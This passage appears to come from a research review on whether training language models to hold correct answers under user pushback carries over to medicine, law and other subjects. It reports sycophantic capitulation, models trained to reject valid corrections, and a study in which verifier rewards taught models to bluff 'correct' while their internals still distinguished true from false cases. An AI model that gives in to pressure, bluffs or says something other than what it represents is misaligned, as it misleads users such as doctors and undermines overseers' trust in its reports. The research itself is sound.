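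Comparing likelihoods works well on trivia because the answer a model finds more plausible is more often the right one. It can also work in a new subject, to the extent that the model's probabilities are good there. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired their trivia-trained 70B model with an untrained 8B model on commonsense reasoning questions. Without that training, the pair's average accuracy after discussion was 78.5 or 73.2 percent, depending on which model spoke first. With it, accuracy was 77.7 or 78.5 percent. The weaker model no longer reduced the stronger one's accuracy, but the best result did not improve.

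### Working it out again

The recalculation that Huang and Zhang saw in Sonnet 4.6 is an example of re-derivation. In their SycoLens experiment, they replayed a conversation up to the model's answer, added one line of pushback and asked for the answer again. A control replay left out only that line, so the difference between the two measures the effect of the pushback. For the arithmetic questions, the model had to say whether a number would be above a threshold after a small program had run for several rounds.

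Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15 percent of control replies, but in 70 to 91 percent of replies to four of the six civil lines of pushback. In those replies it ended on the correct side 85 to 94 percent of the time. Haiku 4.5 usually didn't write out calculations. When a user gave a fairly confident contrary opinion, it switched sides in 98 percent of the replies that showed no calculation. In one transcript it said it would recalculate, then gave a new wrong value without showing any calculation. Huang and Zhang trained neither model, so their results don't show which of these habits training on scored disputes would produce.

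Re-derivation can also protect a wrong answer. On 21 questions, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's own answer with a text they had written from the program's real steps. When the text gave the full derivation, pushback made Sonnet abandon the right answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often than the control did. When it gave just the final value and the verdict, the difference was 17 to 32 points. They then changed one step so that the derivation led to a wrong answer. When the user disputed that answer without naming another, the false derivation reduced the effect of pushback by 29 and 41 points compared with a bare wrong value. Sonnet still did some checking, since it corrected the false derivation in 57 and 38 percent of those replies and abandoned the true one in only 6 and 4 percent. The protection of right answers did not clearly appear again on new questions.

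A model in a dispute about a bylaw has no program steps to redo, and the mere presence of reasoning may have more influence on whether it keeps its answer. On SycoLens's moral questions, writing a rationale made five of the models 6.3 points less likely to give in to a contrary opinion. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but offered no argument, had much of the same effect. A model could therefore defend its reading of a bylaw largely because it has already written a long paragraph supporting it.

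### Separate routes for an opinion and a bare challenge

Studies of model internals suggest that a model could learn to ignore empty challenges without getting better at anything else. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. The researchers ran the same question with and without a user's wrong opinion, copied the activity of individual heads from one run to the other, and checked whether this restored the right answer.

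In Llama-3.1-8B, a small set of attention heads in early layers carried the user's opinion. Disabling them removed most of the capitulation and reduced accuracy only slightly. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same for free-form trivia as for multiple-choice science. A bare "are you sure?" acted through a different set of heads, which suppressed the original answer. Training could therefore weaken the effect of "are you sure?" without weakening the effect of the user's opinion. The model would then keep its answer when asked "are you sure?" but still adopt whatever answer a user names.

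The behavior of larger models is consistent with this. Across ten models replying freely in SycoLens, susceptibility to contrary opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to bare disputes, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. But Chen and colleagues left out subjects that mainly require multi-step computation, so their work can't show what happens inside a model when it re-derives an answer.

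### The case for transfer

One argument that resistance to pushback will transfer depends on three claims: scored disputes teach a model to weigh arguments, weighing arguments is much the same task in medicine as in mathematics, and the model already knows enough medicine to do it. If all three are true, training on mathematics should make the model better at both holding its position and conceding in medicine. Each claim is open to objection.

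**Scored disputes teach a model to weigh arguments.** Abbasloo and Cheng have good evidence that neither of the models they trained simply keeps its answer by default, which is the simplest alternative explanation. They divided the odds that a model keeps its answer when only the model is right by the odds that it does so when only the challenger is right. This ratio would be 1 for a model that ignores the exchange. It rose from 6.0 before training to 9.1 after for Qwen3-8B, and from 4.6 to 10.6 for Gemma-2 9B.

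The ratio does not show that the arguments made the difference, though, because a model that ignored the reasoning and only compared how likely the two answers seemed would also score well above 1. The untrained models also scored well above 1. This matches *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), in which models gave way more often when their original answer was wrong, perhaps because they were less sure of it.

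**A model may learn a general skill of weighing arguments.** Some faults, such as circularity, look alike in every subject, so a model that has learned to notice a circular argument in algebra might also notice one in law. But arguments also rest on premises, and a model can check more of these in some subjects than in others. It can recompute almost every line of an algebraic argument, while the drug dispute depends entirely on a fact about an enzyme, which the model may or may not recall.

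Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested how far steadiness carries over from one kind of question to another. They asked 23 open models a question, told them that several other models all gave a different answer, and asked again. When that different answer was wrong, the models gave up 22.8 percent of their right answers on MMLU, 54.8 percent on the science questions of GPQA and 71.0 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. The models ranked in nearly the same order of steadiness on the two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and GPQA, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Their order on SimpleQA correlated less closely with the other two, at 0.74 and 0.65. The model that was steadiest on both multiple-choice sets still gave up 63 percent of its right answers on SimpleQA.

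Models that process sound show a similar gap. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) found that they were much harder to mislead on spoken math problems than on questions about what they heard, and that they often accepted correct feedback more readily on the math too.

**The model knows enough in the new subject.** Hussain and Nielbo found that, across the 57 subjects of MMLU, models tended to give up right answers more often in subjects where their average accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.92). On SimpleQA, the models gave up 77.5 percent of right answers that were numbers and 74.4 percent that were dates, but 59.8 percent that named a person. A disputed date is therefore one of the hardest cases, because nothing in the answer itself helps the model check it.

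Without that knowledge, a model may respond mainly to the answer a user supplies. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice. Asking again corrected two errors and starting a new chat corrected none, while stating the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. Suggesting plausible wrong answers also overturned many right ones. Telling these small models that an answer was wrong did little to help them find the right one.

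This objection has less force against the strongest current models, which know far more, but knowledge and firmness don't always go together. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to problems about forces in structures, each from a student who insisted the work was wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed 92.5 percent of the solutions but could solve only 86.0 percent of the problems itself. GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed 76.0 percent and solved 64.5 percent. Checking a solution may be easier than producing one, but a model that approved every solution would have scored 100 percent on this part of the test.

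### One tendency or two

Even if a model learns to keep its answers under pushback in a new subject, it may become less willing to accept corrections, and by the same amount. That would happen if one general tendency to stay or switch produced both behaviors. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, argues that this depends on whether the model has room to finish its reasoning.

Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could reply in at most 96 or 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words, or in up to 1,024. Lee then read off the final answer. Suppose a model starts with accuracy *a*, gives up a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy then changes by

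Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

so pushback helps when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), the break-even accuracy. The table gives examples, with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in the last row.

| Model and questions | Token limit | Accuracy before | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59.4% | −1.3 |
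| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76.1% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 62.6% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77.4% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74.2% | −1.2 |

With more room, Qwen3-4B corrected over three times as many of its mistakes and gave up only somewhat more of its right answers. OLMo-2 7B started above its break-even accuracy, so it had more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct. It did slightly worse overall, which is consistent with the break-even rule, but the loss could be due to chance.

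Lee also looked inside the models for a shared cause of switching away from right and wrong answers. Lee trained a simple classifier on questions the models had answered wrongly to predict whether they would switch answers, then applied it to questions they had answered correctly. The classifier helped predict which correct answers the models would give up when replies were short, even after accounting for their initial confidence, but it added nothing when replies were long. A general readiness to switch seems to affect right and wrong answers alike when a model has to answer quickly, while reasoning seems to let the model treat them differently.

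Under short-reply conditions, Lee also tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. In Qwen3-4B, one pattern cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the challenge never contained an argument.

Reasoning before answering probably helps more in some subjects than in others. Hussain and Nielbo had their models reason step by step before answering the unanimous group. In 20 MMLU subjects, mainly mathematics and physical sciences, the models kept right answers 7.2 points more often and accepted right corrections 9.6 points more often. In the other 37, which they describe as recall subjects, neither rate changed clearly. They divided the subjects this way after seeing an overall pattern, but someone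 who knew nothing about the study and used only their written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

Five other prompts, which asked for an immediate answer, made the models firmer but also less open to correction. The strongest raised the holding rate on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered the acceptance of right answers by 15.3 points. Even a prompt that told the models to decide on the merits raised the holding rate by 4.9 points and lowered acceptance by 10.7.

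More reasoning isn't a reliable fix for small models. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by showing them answers from six simulated peers. Compared with a divided group, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate at which the models abandoned right answers by 47.3 points. Unanimous right peers raised the rate at which they corrected wrong answers by only 18.8 points, although the questions the models had first answered wrongly were probably harder. Step-by-step reasoning helped only against unanimous wrong peers, and asking the models to reflect made them less willing to change any answer, right or wrong.

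### When training against capitulation blocks good evidence

The August 2026 study by Ma and colleagues tested whether training can separate resisting pressure from accepting evidence. After a right answer, a user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. After a wrong answer, the model received evidence for the right one, either as a neutral reference note or in the user's own voice. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure people and works, fact-checking and numerical word problems. Ma and colleagues trained four small open models with DPO to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both.

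Training to resist pressure made models give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, it also made them worse at accepting evidence. This happened even on word problems, where a model should be able to check the evidence. There, Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers 25.9 points less often, but it also accepted correct worked solutions less often, by 18.3 points when they came as a note and 53.2 points when they came from the user. The model seems to have learned to distrust users in particular. When the same model was trained only to accept evidence, it accepted those notes 15.0 points more often but also gave in to pressure 11.7 points more often.

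Training a model to resist pressure does not always make it less willing to accept evidence. On questions about obscure people and works, pressure training cut the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave up by 41.9 points and raised its acceptance of evidence by about 10 points. Training on both goals at once also improved both behaviors for this model on three of the four datasets. Across all the models, though, joint training failed to improve both in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

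Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to overlap between the parts of a model involved in giving way to pressure and those involved in accepting evidence. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in giving way to pressure were also among the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. The average changes that pressure and evidence caused in the models' internal activity also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee measured a similar quantity, found that randomly shuffled labels also gave values of 0.6 to 0.9, and withdrew the measurement. Pressure and evidence also both arrive as a new message after an answer, which may account for some of the similarity.

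Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a similar problem with simple agreement. Buchan presented Llama-3-8B with pairs of opposite claims, such as that the Earth is flat and that it is round, each in a separate conversation. A model that agrees with both claims is following the user. When Buchan steered the model away from agreeing, its agreement fell by 89 percent on topics where it had endorsed both sides, but also by 14 percent on true factual statements. The two kinds of agreement had distinct patterns inside the model, but the steering acted on both equally. Training or steering may therefore fail to use the difference between deferring to a user and agreeing with a fact, even when the model represents it.

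### Firmness without judgment

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no decisions, has separate measures for how well someone distinguishes two cases and how readily they say yes. In a dispute, holding an answer counts as saying yes. Sensitivity is *z*(holding rate when right) minus *z*(holding rate when wrong), where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Half the sum of the two *z* values measures the model's lean toward holding. The following values come from Abbasloo and Cheng's rates.

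| Model | Training | Sensitivity | Lean toward holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 1.08 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 1.30 | +0.57 |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 0.82 | −1.08 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 1.39 | +0.56 |

Both models' sensitivity improved, but their lean changed far more. The figures are approximate because the method assumes two bell curves of equal width, and because the trained models were defending somewhat different first answers.

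A lean toward holding an answer can carry over without any knowledge of the new subject, but sensitivity requires some way to tell who is right. A model that learned to tell by redoing calculations may have no equivalent for a drug interaction or a date. If Qwen3-8B took its new lean into a subject where it had no idea who was right, it would hold 72 percent of its answers, right or wrong, up from 32 percent before training. A test that counted only capitulation would record a gain of almost 40 points and miss the equal rise in valid corrections rejected.

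Even the lean may not carry over completely. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) made the same separation for decisions about whether to act. Models that more readily approved destructive actions also more readily approved slight overshoots on other questions in the same test, with a correlation of 0.88 across 27 models. But a model's lean on that test was almost uncorrelated (−0.01) with its lean on another benchmark, When2Call. If firmness under pushback behaves the same way, a model that learned it on algebra might stay firm on law exam questions in the same format but not in an ordinary conversation about a lease.

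## Whether ordinary training on math and code makes models firmer

In most training on math and code, no one disputes the model's answers. This training could still make a model firmer as a side effect, because a model that has worked out a problem correctly has reason to keep its answer. A comparison of finished models seems to support this, but studies that follow one model through its training mostly do not.

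### Nine reasoning models under repeated challenge

Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, largely by rewarding right answers in math and code. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared nine of these models with GPT-4o, an older, ordinary chat model from OpenAI, on 700 multiple-choice questions across 39 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, a simulated user sent eight challenges in a row, in random order, none of which contained an argument. They included "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise, an appeal to what most people think and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

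Eight of the nine reasoning models were steadier than GPT-4o on the study's main score, which weights early replies so heavily that one early lapse lowers the score more than all later lapses together. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o only narrowly on this score, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did not beat it. On plain accuracy, averaged over the eight challenges, GPT-4o scored 91.3 percent and the other seven reasoning models scored between 95.0 and 98.9 percent.

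| Model | Right at first, of 700 | Still right after one challenge | Average over eight challenges | Right answers given up at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 30 (5%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 97.4% | 98.9% | 33 (6%) |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 96.5% | 95.0% | 128 (20%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 98.3% | 89.9% | 260 (40%) |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 95.2% | 86.3% | 347 (52%) |

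Claude 4.5 started with the most right answers but was the worst at keeping them under pushback, so even a strong model can be accurate without being firm. It had this problem only when the challenges were repeated. After a single challenge, all nine models still had at least 95 percent of their right answers, and DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-5.1. Many of the lapses were temporary. On 173 of the 347 questions, Claude 4.5 gave at least two wrong replies and then returned to the right answer.

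Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. Claiming expertise was the least effective for most of them, while "Most people disagree with this" worked especially well on Claude 4.5.

The subjects included eight in medicine and health, six in the humanities, three in law and eleven in science, mathematics and engineering. Accuracy under challenge stayed relatively stable in the humanities and medicine but fell further in law and the social sciences. That doesn't match a simple split between subjects where a model can calculate and those where it can't. But the statistical comparisons with GPT-4o pool all 39 subjects, so they don't show whether the reasoning models' advantage is as large in law as in other subjects.

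The advantage can't be credited to math and code training alone, because GPT-4o differs from the nine models in age, data and every stage of training. Li and colleagues also challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly. There is some reason to worry about this, because when they measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer's words, it averaged 93.5 percent and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

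### Math and medicine, before and after

A cleaner test compares one model immediately before and after RLVR. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) could do this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* because the developers of three small open models had published a copy from each stage of training. Two of these models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, finish with RLVR.

The researchers drew 500 school math problems from GSM8K and 500 medical questions from MedQuAD. After a model answered, another model wrote rebuttals that argued for a wrong answer if the first model had been correct and for the right answer if it had not. The rebuttals ranged from a bare contradiction to an invented journal article. The third model, SmolLM3 3B, has no RLVR stage, but its developers gave it an intermediate round of training on reasoning material, so the table includes it for comparison.

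| Model | Copy tested | Right math answers given up | Right medical answers given up | Wrong math answers corrected | Wrong medical answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Before RLVR | 53.5% | 82.2% | 40.4% | 77.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | After RLVR | 60.6% | 81.6% | 37.8% | 80.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Before RLVR | 23.0% | 69.9% | 73.5% | 82.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B | After RLVR | 24.6% | 71.9% | 62.3% | 84.5% |
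| SmolLM3 3B | Before reasoning material | 65.6% | 66.1% | 83.7% | 66.2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | After reasoning material | 8.2% | 69.6% | 49.8% | 57.4% |

RLVR made neither model firmer in math or medicine. After RLVR, OLMo 3 gave up more of its right math answers under pushback. Tülu 3 kept about as many as before but became worse at accepting valid corrections in math. The medical figures changed by three points or less, which is within the margin of error.

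Training SmolLM3 on reasoning material nearly eliminated capitulation in math, where the model can recalculate its answer, but did not reduce it in medicine. After the training, the model also accepted valid corrections in math much less often. This evidence comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, which learned from written examples rather than from a verifier's reward. The prompt for the earliest version also differed from the usual chat format, but it did so in both subjects.

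Over post-training, the work developers do after a model has learned from raw text, the gap widened between how often models gave up right answers under pushback in math and in medicine. Tülu 3 gave up 54.6 percent of its right math answers and 61.2 percent of its right medical ones at the start, and 24.6 and 71.9 percent at the end. The final SmolLM3 gave up 25.2 percent in math and 80.2 percent in medicine, although the rates for its earliest version were similar in the two subjects.

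Some of that gap may come from the grading. A math answer is a number, while a medical answer is a paragraph that a language model graded by comparing it with the first 600 characters of a reference text. Half of the rebuttals were notes placed before the question that stated an answer, so they weren't pushback on an answer the model had already given. Yang and colleagues report both kinds together. These problems make the medical levels uncertain, but they applied equally before and after RLVR.

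In a separate test of opinions, the user described a personal view and then asked for the model's. OLMo 3 sided with the user 81.8 percent of the time before RLVR and 93.5 percent after it, the largest rise of any training stage for that model. Tülu 3's rate rose from 92.0 to 93.5 percent. Nobody knows which part of OLMo 3's final stage caused its rise, but the result counts against the idea that training with verifiable rewards is at least harmless to a model's independence.

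### A larger lead and a weaker defense

A model can also change its answer less often without giving the user's claim any less weight. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two by reading the probabilities a model assigns to the lettered options of a question. They call the model's preference for its own answer over the user's the gap, and the amount by which the claim shrinks it the push. Both are in log-odds:

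push = gap before the claim − gap after the claim

If the gap is 5, the odds are about 148 to 1 in favor of the model's answer. A push of 3 reduces the gap to 2, or about 7 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. The same push would overturn an answer that started with a gap of 2.

Across 13 copies of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, post-training multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the second-best by two to twenty, while accuracy on MMLU rose by only a few points. The later copies changed their answers less often when the user's claim came with the question, mainly because they started with larger leads; the claim itself moved them no less. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct. In Tülu 3, the lead grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and again during preference training. It did not change between preference training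 and the final copy, so the RLVR stage added no firmness by this measure either.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models straight from pre-training mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained copy gave up right answers more often than the model it came from, even where its lead had been large. When the reply named another option, the post-trained copies gave up between 61 and 100 percent of their right answers, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question.

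This seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that models straight from pre-training gave up most of their right answers. But the rebuttals in that study always named an answer, and the prompt for models without a chat format ended with "Revised Answer:", which is close to a request for a new one. Yao and colleagues agree that models at this stage defer to a claim that names an answer. Post-training added a tendency to give way to an objection with no content.

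Yao and colleagues tested only models that pick an answer letter without reasoning first, and they did not report results for math and medicine separately.

### What math training carries into open conversation

Ordinary math training may not reliably make models firmer, but it does change their behavior in other ways outside math. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far those changes extend. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the training questions and the reward together, so the researchers varied them separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no post-training, and used the same algorithm and number of prompts (5,000). The prompts were competition math, questions from many subjects with stored answers, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, which scores a whole reply by predicting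 human preferences, without seeing a reference answer.

| Training prompts | Reward | Math (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
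| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The chat scores measure how often a judge model preferred the model's reply to one from an older GPT-4 model. Math training with a verifier raised the code score by 24 points, although the math prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved the chat scores, but they remained far below those of the model trained on chat with a reward model. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, also scored lower than the chat-trained model, with 30.3 and 65.0 on the two chat tests.

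Part of the chat gain from math training may come from learning basic chat skills, such as ending a reply. Before training, a quarter of the model's Arena-Hard replies ran until they hit the length limit, and afterwards only 3 percent did. When Yin and colleagues started instead from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to chat, math training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2.

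Every test in the study had a single turn, so the results don't show whether any of these models would keep a correct answer when a user objected. Better chat scores would not show this either, because a reward model may score agreeable replies higher. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues describe found that preference models often favor sycophantic answers if they are well written. The chat-trained model could therefore have the highest chat score in the table and also give in most readily.

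The design would still suit the question well. An experimenter could put the same medical and legal objections to each of these models and see whether the reward or the subject of the prompts affected firmness. Both comparisons are needed because chat training improved math performance almost as much as math training did, even though only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Similarly, if a math-trained model turned out to be firmer, training on other material might have made it just as firm.

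### Why the comparisons disagree

Li and colleagues found that seven of nine reasoning models clearly outperformed GPT-4o under challenge, but Abbasloo and Cheng found that rewarding accuracy alone gave two small models no skill at handling challenges. The most important difference is that Abbasloo and Cheng's measure of skill includes conceding when the challenger is right, while Li and colleagues never gave their models a correct challenge.

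The studies also used different challenges. In the larger comparison, the simulated user made assertions, insulted the model and appealed to popular opinion, but never gave an argument. Abbasloo and Cheng's challengers argued for a particular answer. A model can withstand "That is a stupid response!" by repeating its answer, or by checking its work and finding nothing new to consider, but it needs to do more to withstand a plausible wrong derivation.

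Reply length is a tempting explanation, since reasoning models can rework a problem after each objection. The small runs by Yin and colleagues did not give their models that habit. Math replies stayed at around 500 tokens, about the same as before training. But longer work does not guarantee steadiness. GPT-OSS took about 15 seconds per question for all nine replies and was among the steadiest models. DeepSeek-R1 took 286 seconds and was among the least steady. (Server speeds account for some of this.)

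Model size probably matters less than it appears to. When Yao and colleagues tested models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, those without post-training held their answers only slightly more firmly than smaller ones, and a user's claim moved them about as much. An 8-billion-parameter Llama with post-training had a larger lead than the 70-billion-parameter version without it. These tests placed the claim before the question, so they don't rule out an effect of size in conversation.

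The remaining possibility is that firmness emerges only with much more training. Abbasloo and Cheng trained on 476 questions, while a frontier laboratory can train on far more. No comparison here isolates the effect of scale. DeepSeek-R1's results are a reason not to assume that more training is enough, because its developers trained it heavily with verifiable rewards and it still gave up 40 percent of its right answers at some point.

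### When a verifiable reward teaches bluffing

Training with a verifier can also produce the wrong kind of firmness if the verifier can check only one of two possible answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short programs were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, and a check could confirm this. The answer "correct" was never checked and always earned the same fixed reward, even when the program was buggy.

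Let *b* be the payment for saying "correct", *r* the payment for a working counterexample, and *p* the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy program, trying honestly earns *pr* on average and bluffing earns *b*. Training reinforces whichever pays better, so honesty should survive when

*pr*/*b* > 1

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models began with a *p* of 0.735. With *r* set at 1, it should learn to bluff if the reward for "correct" is 0.8 and stay honest if that reward is 0.5. They tested the rule in seven conditions, which covered code, logic puzzles and math problems on which the model could say "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended in bluffing, and both code models ended up bluffing at a ratio of 0.95.

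The runs did not follow the formula exactly. Learning to answer "correct" on sound programs makes a model say it on buggy ones too, so runs just above the threshold drifted toward bluffing before they recovered. Just below the threshold, some logic runs avoided collapsing into bluffing because practice improved their honest attempts faster than bluffing replaced them. When the researchers instead rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate, every run below the threshold collapsed.

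Increasing the reward for the honest verdict helped only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training.

The internal activity of the models that bluffed still distinguished true cases from false ones. On the logic puzzles, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity before the reward training began. After the collapse, when the model gave nearly every case the same answer, the classifier still ranked true and false cases correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time.

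Ordinary math training avoids this problem because the verifier can check every final answer against a stored one. A milder problem remains: if a wrong answer isn't penalized and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained to reason with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was 17.4 and 17.1 percent, respectively. A version trained to imitate a reasoning model's answers left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. With either kind of training, the model gives many more unreliable answers that a user might dispute.

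The bluffing result applies more directly if a developer tries to reward behavior under pushback on questions with no reference answer. Bottman and Oblomkov did not stage any disputes, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a grader gives 0.5 to any confident defense of a diagnosis, because it cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right, and gives 1 to a concession only if it can confirm the mistake, which it can do for 40 percent of justified concessions. When the doctor pushing back is right, conceding scores 0.4 on average and defending the error scores 0.5, so the model learns to defend its errors. If the grader instead gave 0.5 to every polite concession and rewarded a defense only when it could confirm the diagnosis, the model would learn, by the same arithmetic, to give in when it was right. In both cases the model might still represent the right diagnosis internally while telling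 the doctor something else.

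## Experiments that train on one subject and test on another

None of the following experiments trains a model only on disputes about math and code and then challenges its answers in medicine, law and history. One trains only on math but also tests on math, and the others train on school science, general knowledge, mixed exam questions or number puzzles. They are still useful because their tests differ from the training to varying degrees. Some change only the questions, while others change the wording of the challenge, the dataset, the kind of sycophancy or the whole task.

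### New questions in the same subjects

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) ran the experiment that trains on math alone, in *BrokenMath*. A language model turned competition problems from 2025 into false but plausible statements, and a medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad reworded or discarded the weak ones, which left 504. The researchers then asked models to prove these statements, and counted a model as sycophantic if it missed the flaw and offered a proof. The user's error is in the question rather than in pushback on an earlier answer, but the model still has to contradict the user.

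To build training data, Petrov and colleagues altered half of about 15,000 other math problems in the same way, without the expert's check. They collected more than 30,000 replies from Qwen3-4B and kept 13,000 that either disproved a false statement and recovered the true one, or attempted an unaltered problem. They fine-tuned the model on a subset in which 90 percent of the examples dealt with false statements. Its sycophancy rate on the 504 test problems fell only from 55.6 to 51.0 percent. If each problem counts once and the two runs are independent, that drop is about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it. Without fine-tuning, the same model's rate fell to 43.1 percent when it repeatedly checked and revised its own proof.

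Mathematical ability may explain part of the difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-4B accepted 67.0 percent of the false statements when it could not prove the original problem, and 43.8 percent when it could. Examples of other statements being rejected do little to help a model see why a new one is false. But 43.8 percent is still high, so ability is not the whole explanation.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model keeps correct answers and gives up wrong ones on new questions. They used 1,300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 100 in each of 13 subjects including law, health and history, and 946 safety questions, each with one safe answer. They split the questions evenly between training and test, with every subject in both. After answering a question, Llama-3.1-8B faced three rounds of argument for a plausible wrong option if its answer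 was correct, or for the right option if its answer was wrong. The arguments appealed to evidence, logic, experts, authorities or emotions, or simply repeated the answer.

The researchers trained the model with DPO to prefer replies that refuted misleading arguments and accepted correct ones. A comparison version learned only to refute. The table also gives sensitivity, which measures how well a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity is calculated from the published rates, counting every uncorrected answer as held.

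| Training | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: sensitivity | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 0.41 | 94.2% | 71.7% | −1.00 |
| Refuting only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.44 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.22 |
| Refuting and accepting | 73.5% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 14.0% | 70.3% | 1.61 |

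Training the model only to refute pushback made it keep almost all of its answers. On knowledge questions, its sensitivity to whether an answer was right barely changed, so nearly all of the change was a stronger tendency to keep any answer. Balanced training worked well on safety questions, where the untrained model had given up right answers more readily than wrong ones. On knowledge questions, the model with balanced training still gave up almost three-quarters of its right answers, even though it had practiced disputes in the same 13 subjects.

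A likely reason for the difference is that one rule, choosing the safe option, answers many safety questions. Balanced training raised the model's first-answer accuracy on these questions from 72.0 to 89.0 percent, which suggests that it had learned to recognize the safe option and could do so on safety questions it had never seen. First-answer accuracy on the knowledge questions stayed near 37.5 percent, and there is no similar rule for telling which statement about a contract or a kidney is true. If this explanation is right, a model can learn to judge disputes in a new area when the right answers there share a recognizable pattern, but will gain much less when each answer depends on a separate fact.

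### A new wording of the same challenge

People who dispute a diagnosis will not use the sentence that a developer wrote for the training data. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, measured how much a change of wording matters. Their method, SMART, first searches through many possible lines of reasoning, trying more branches wherever the model is unsure how to continue. It scores each step by how much the step reduces uncertainty about the answer:

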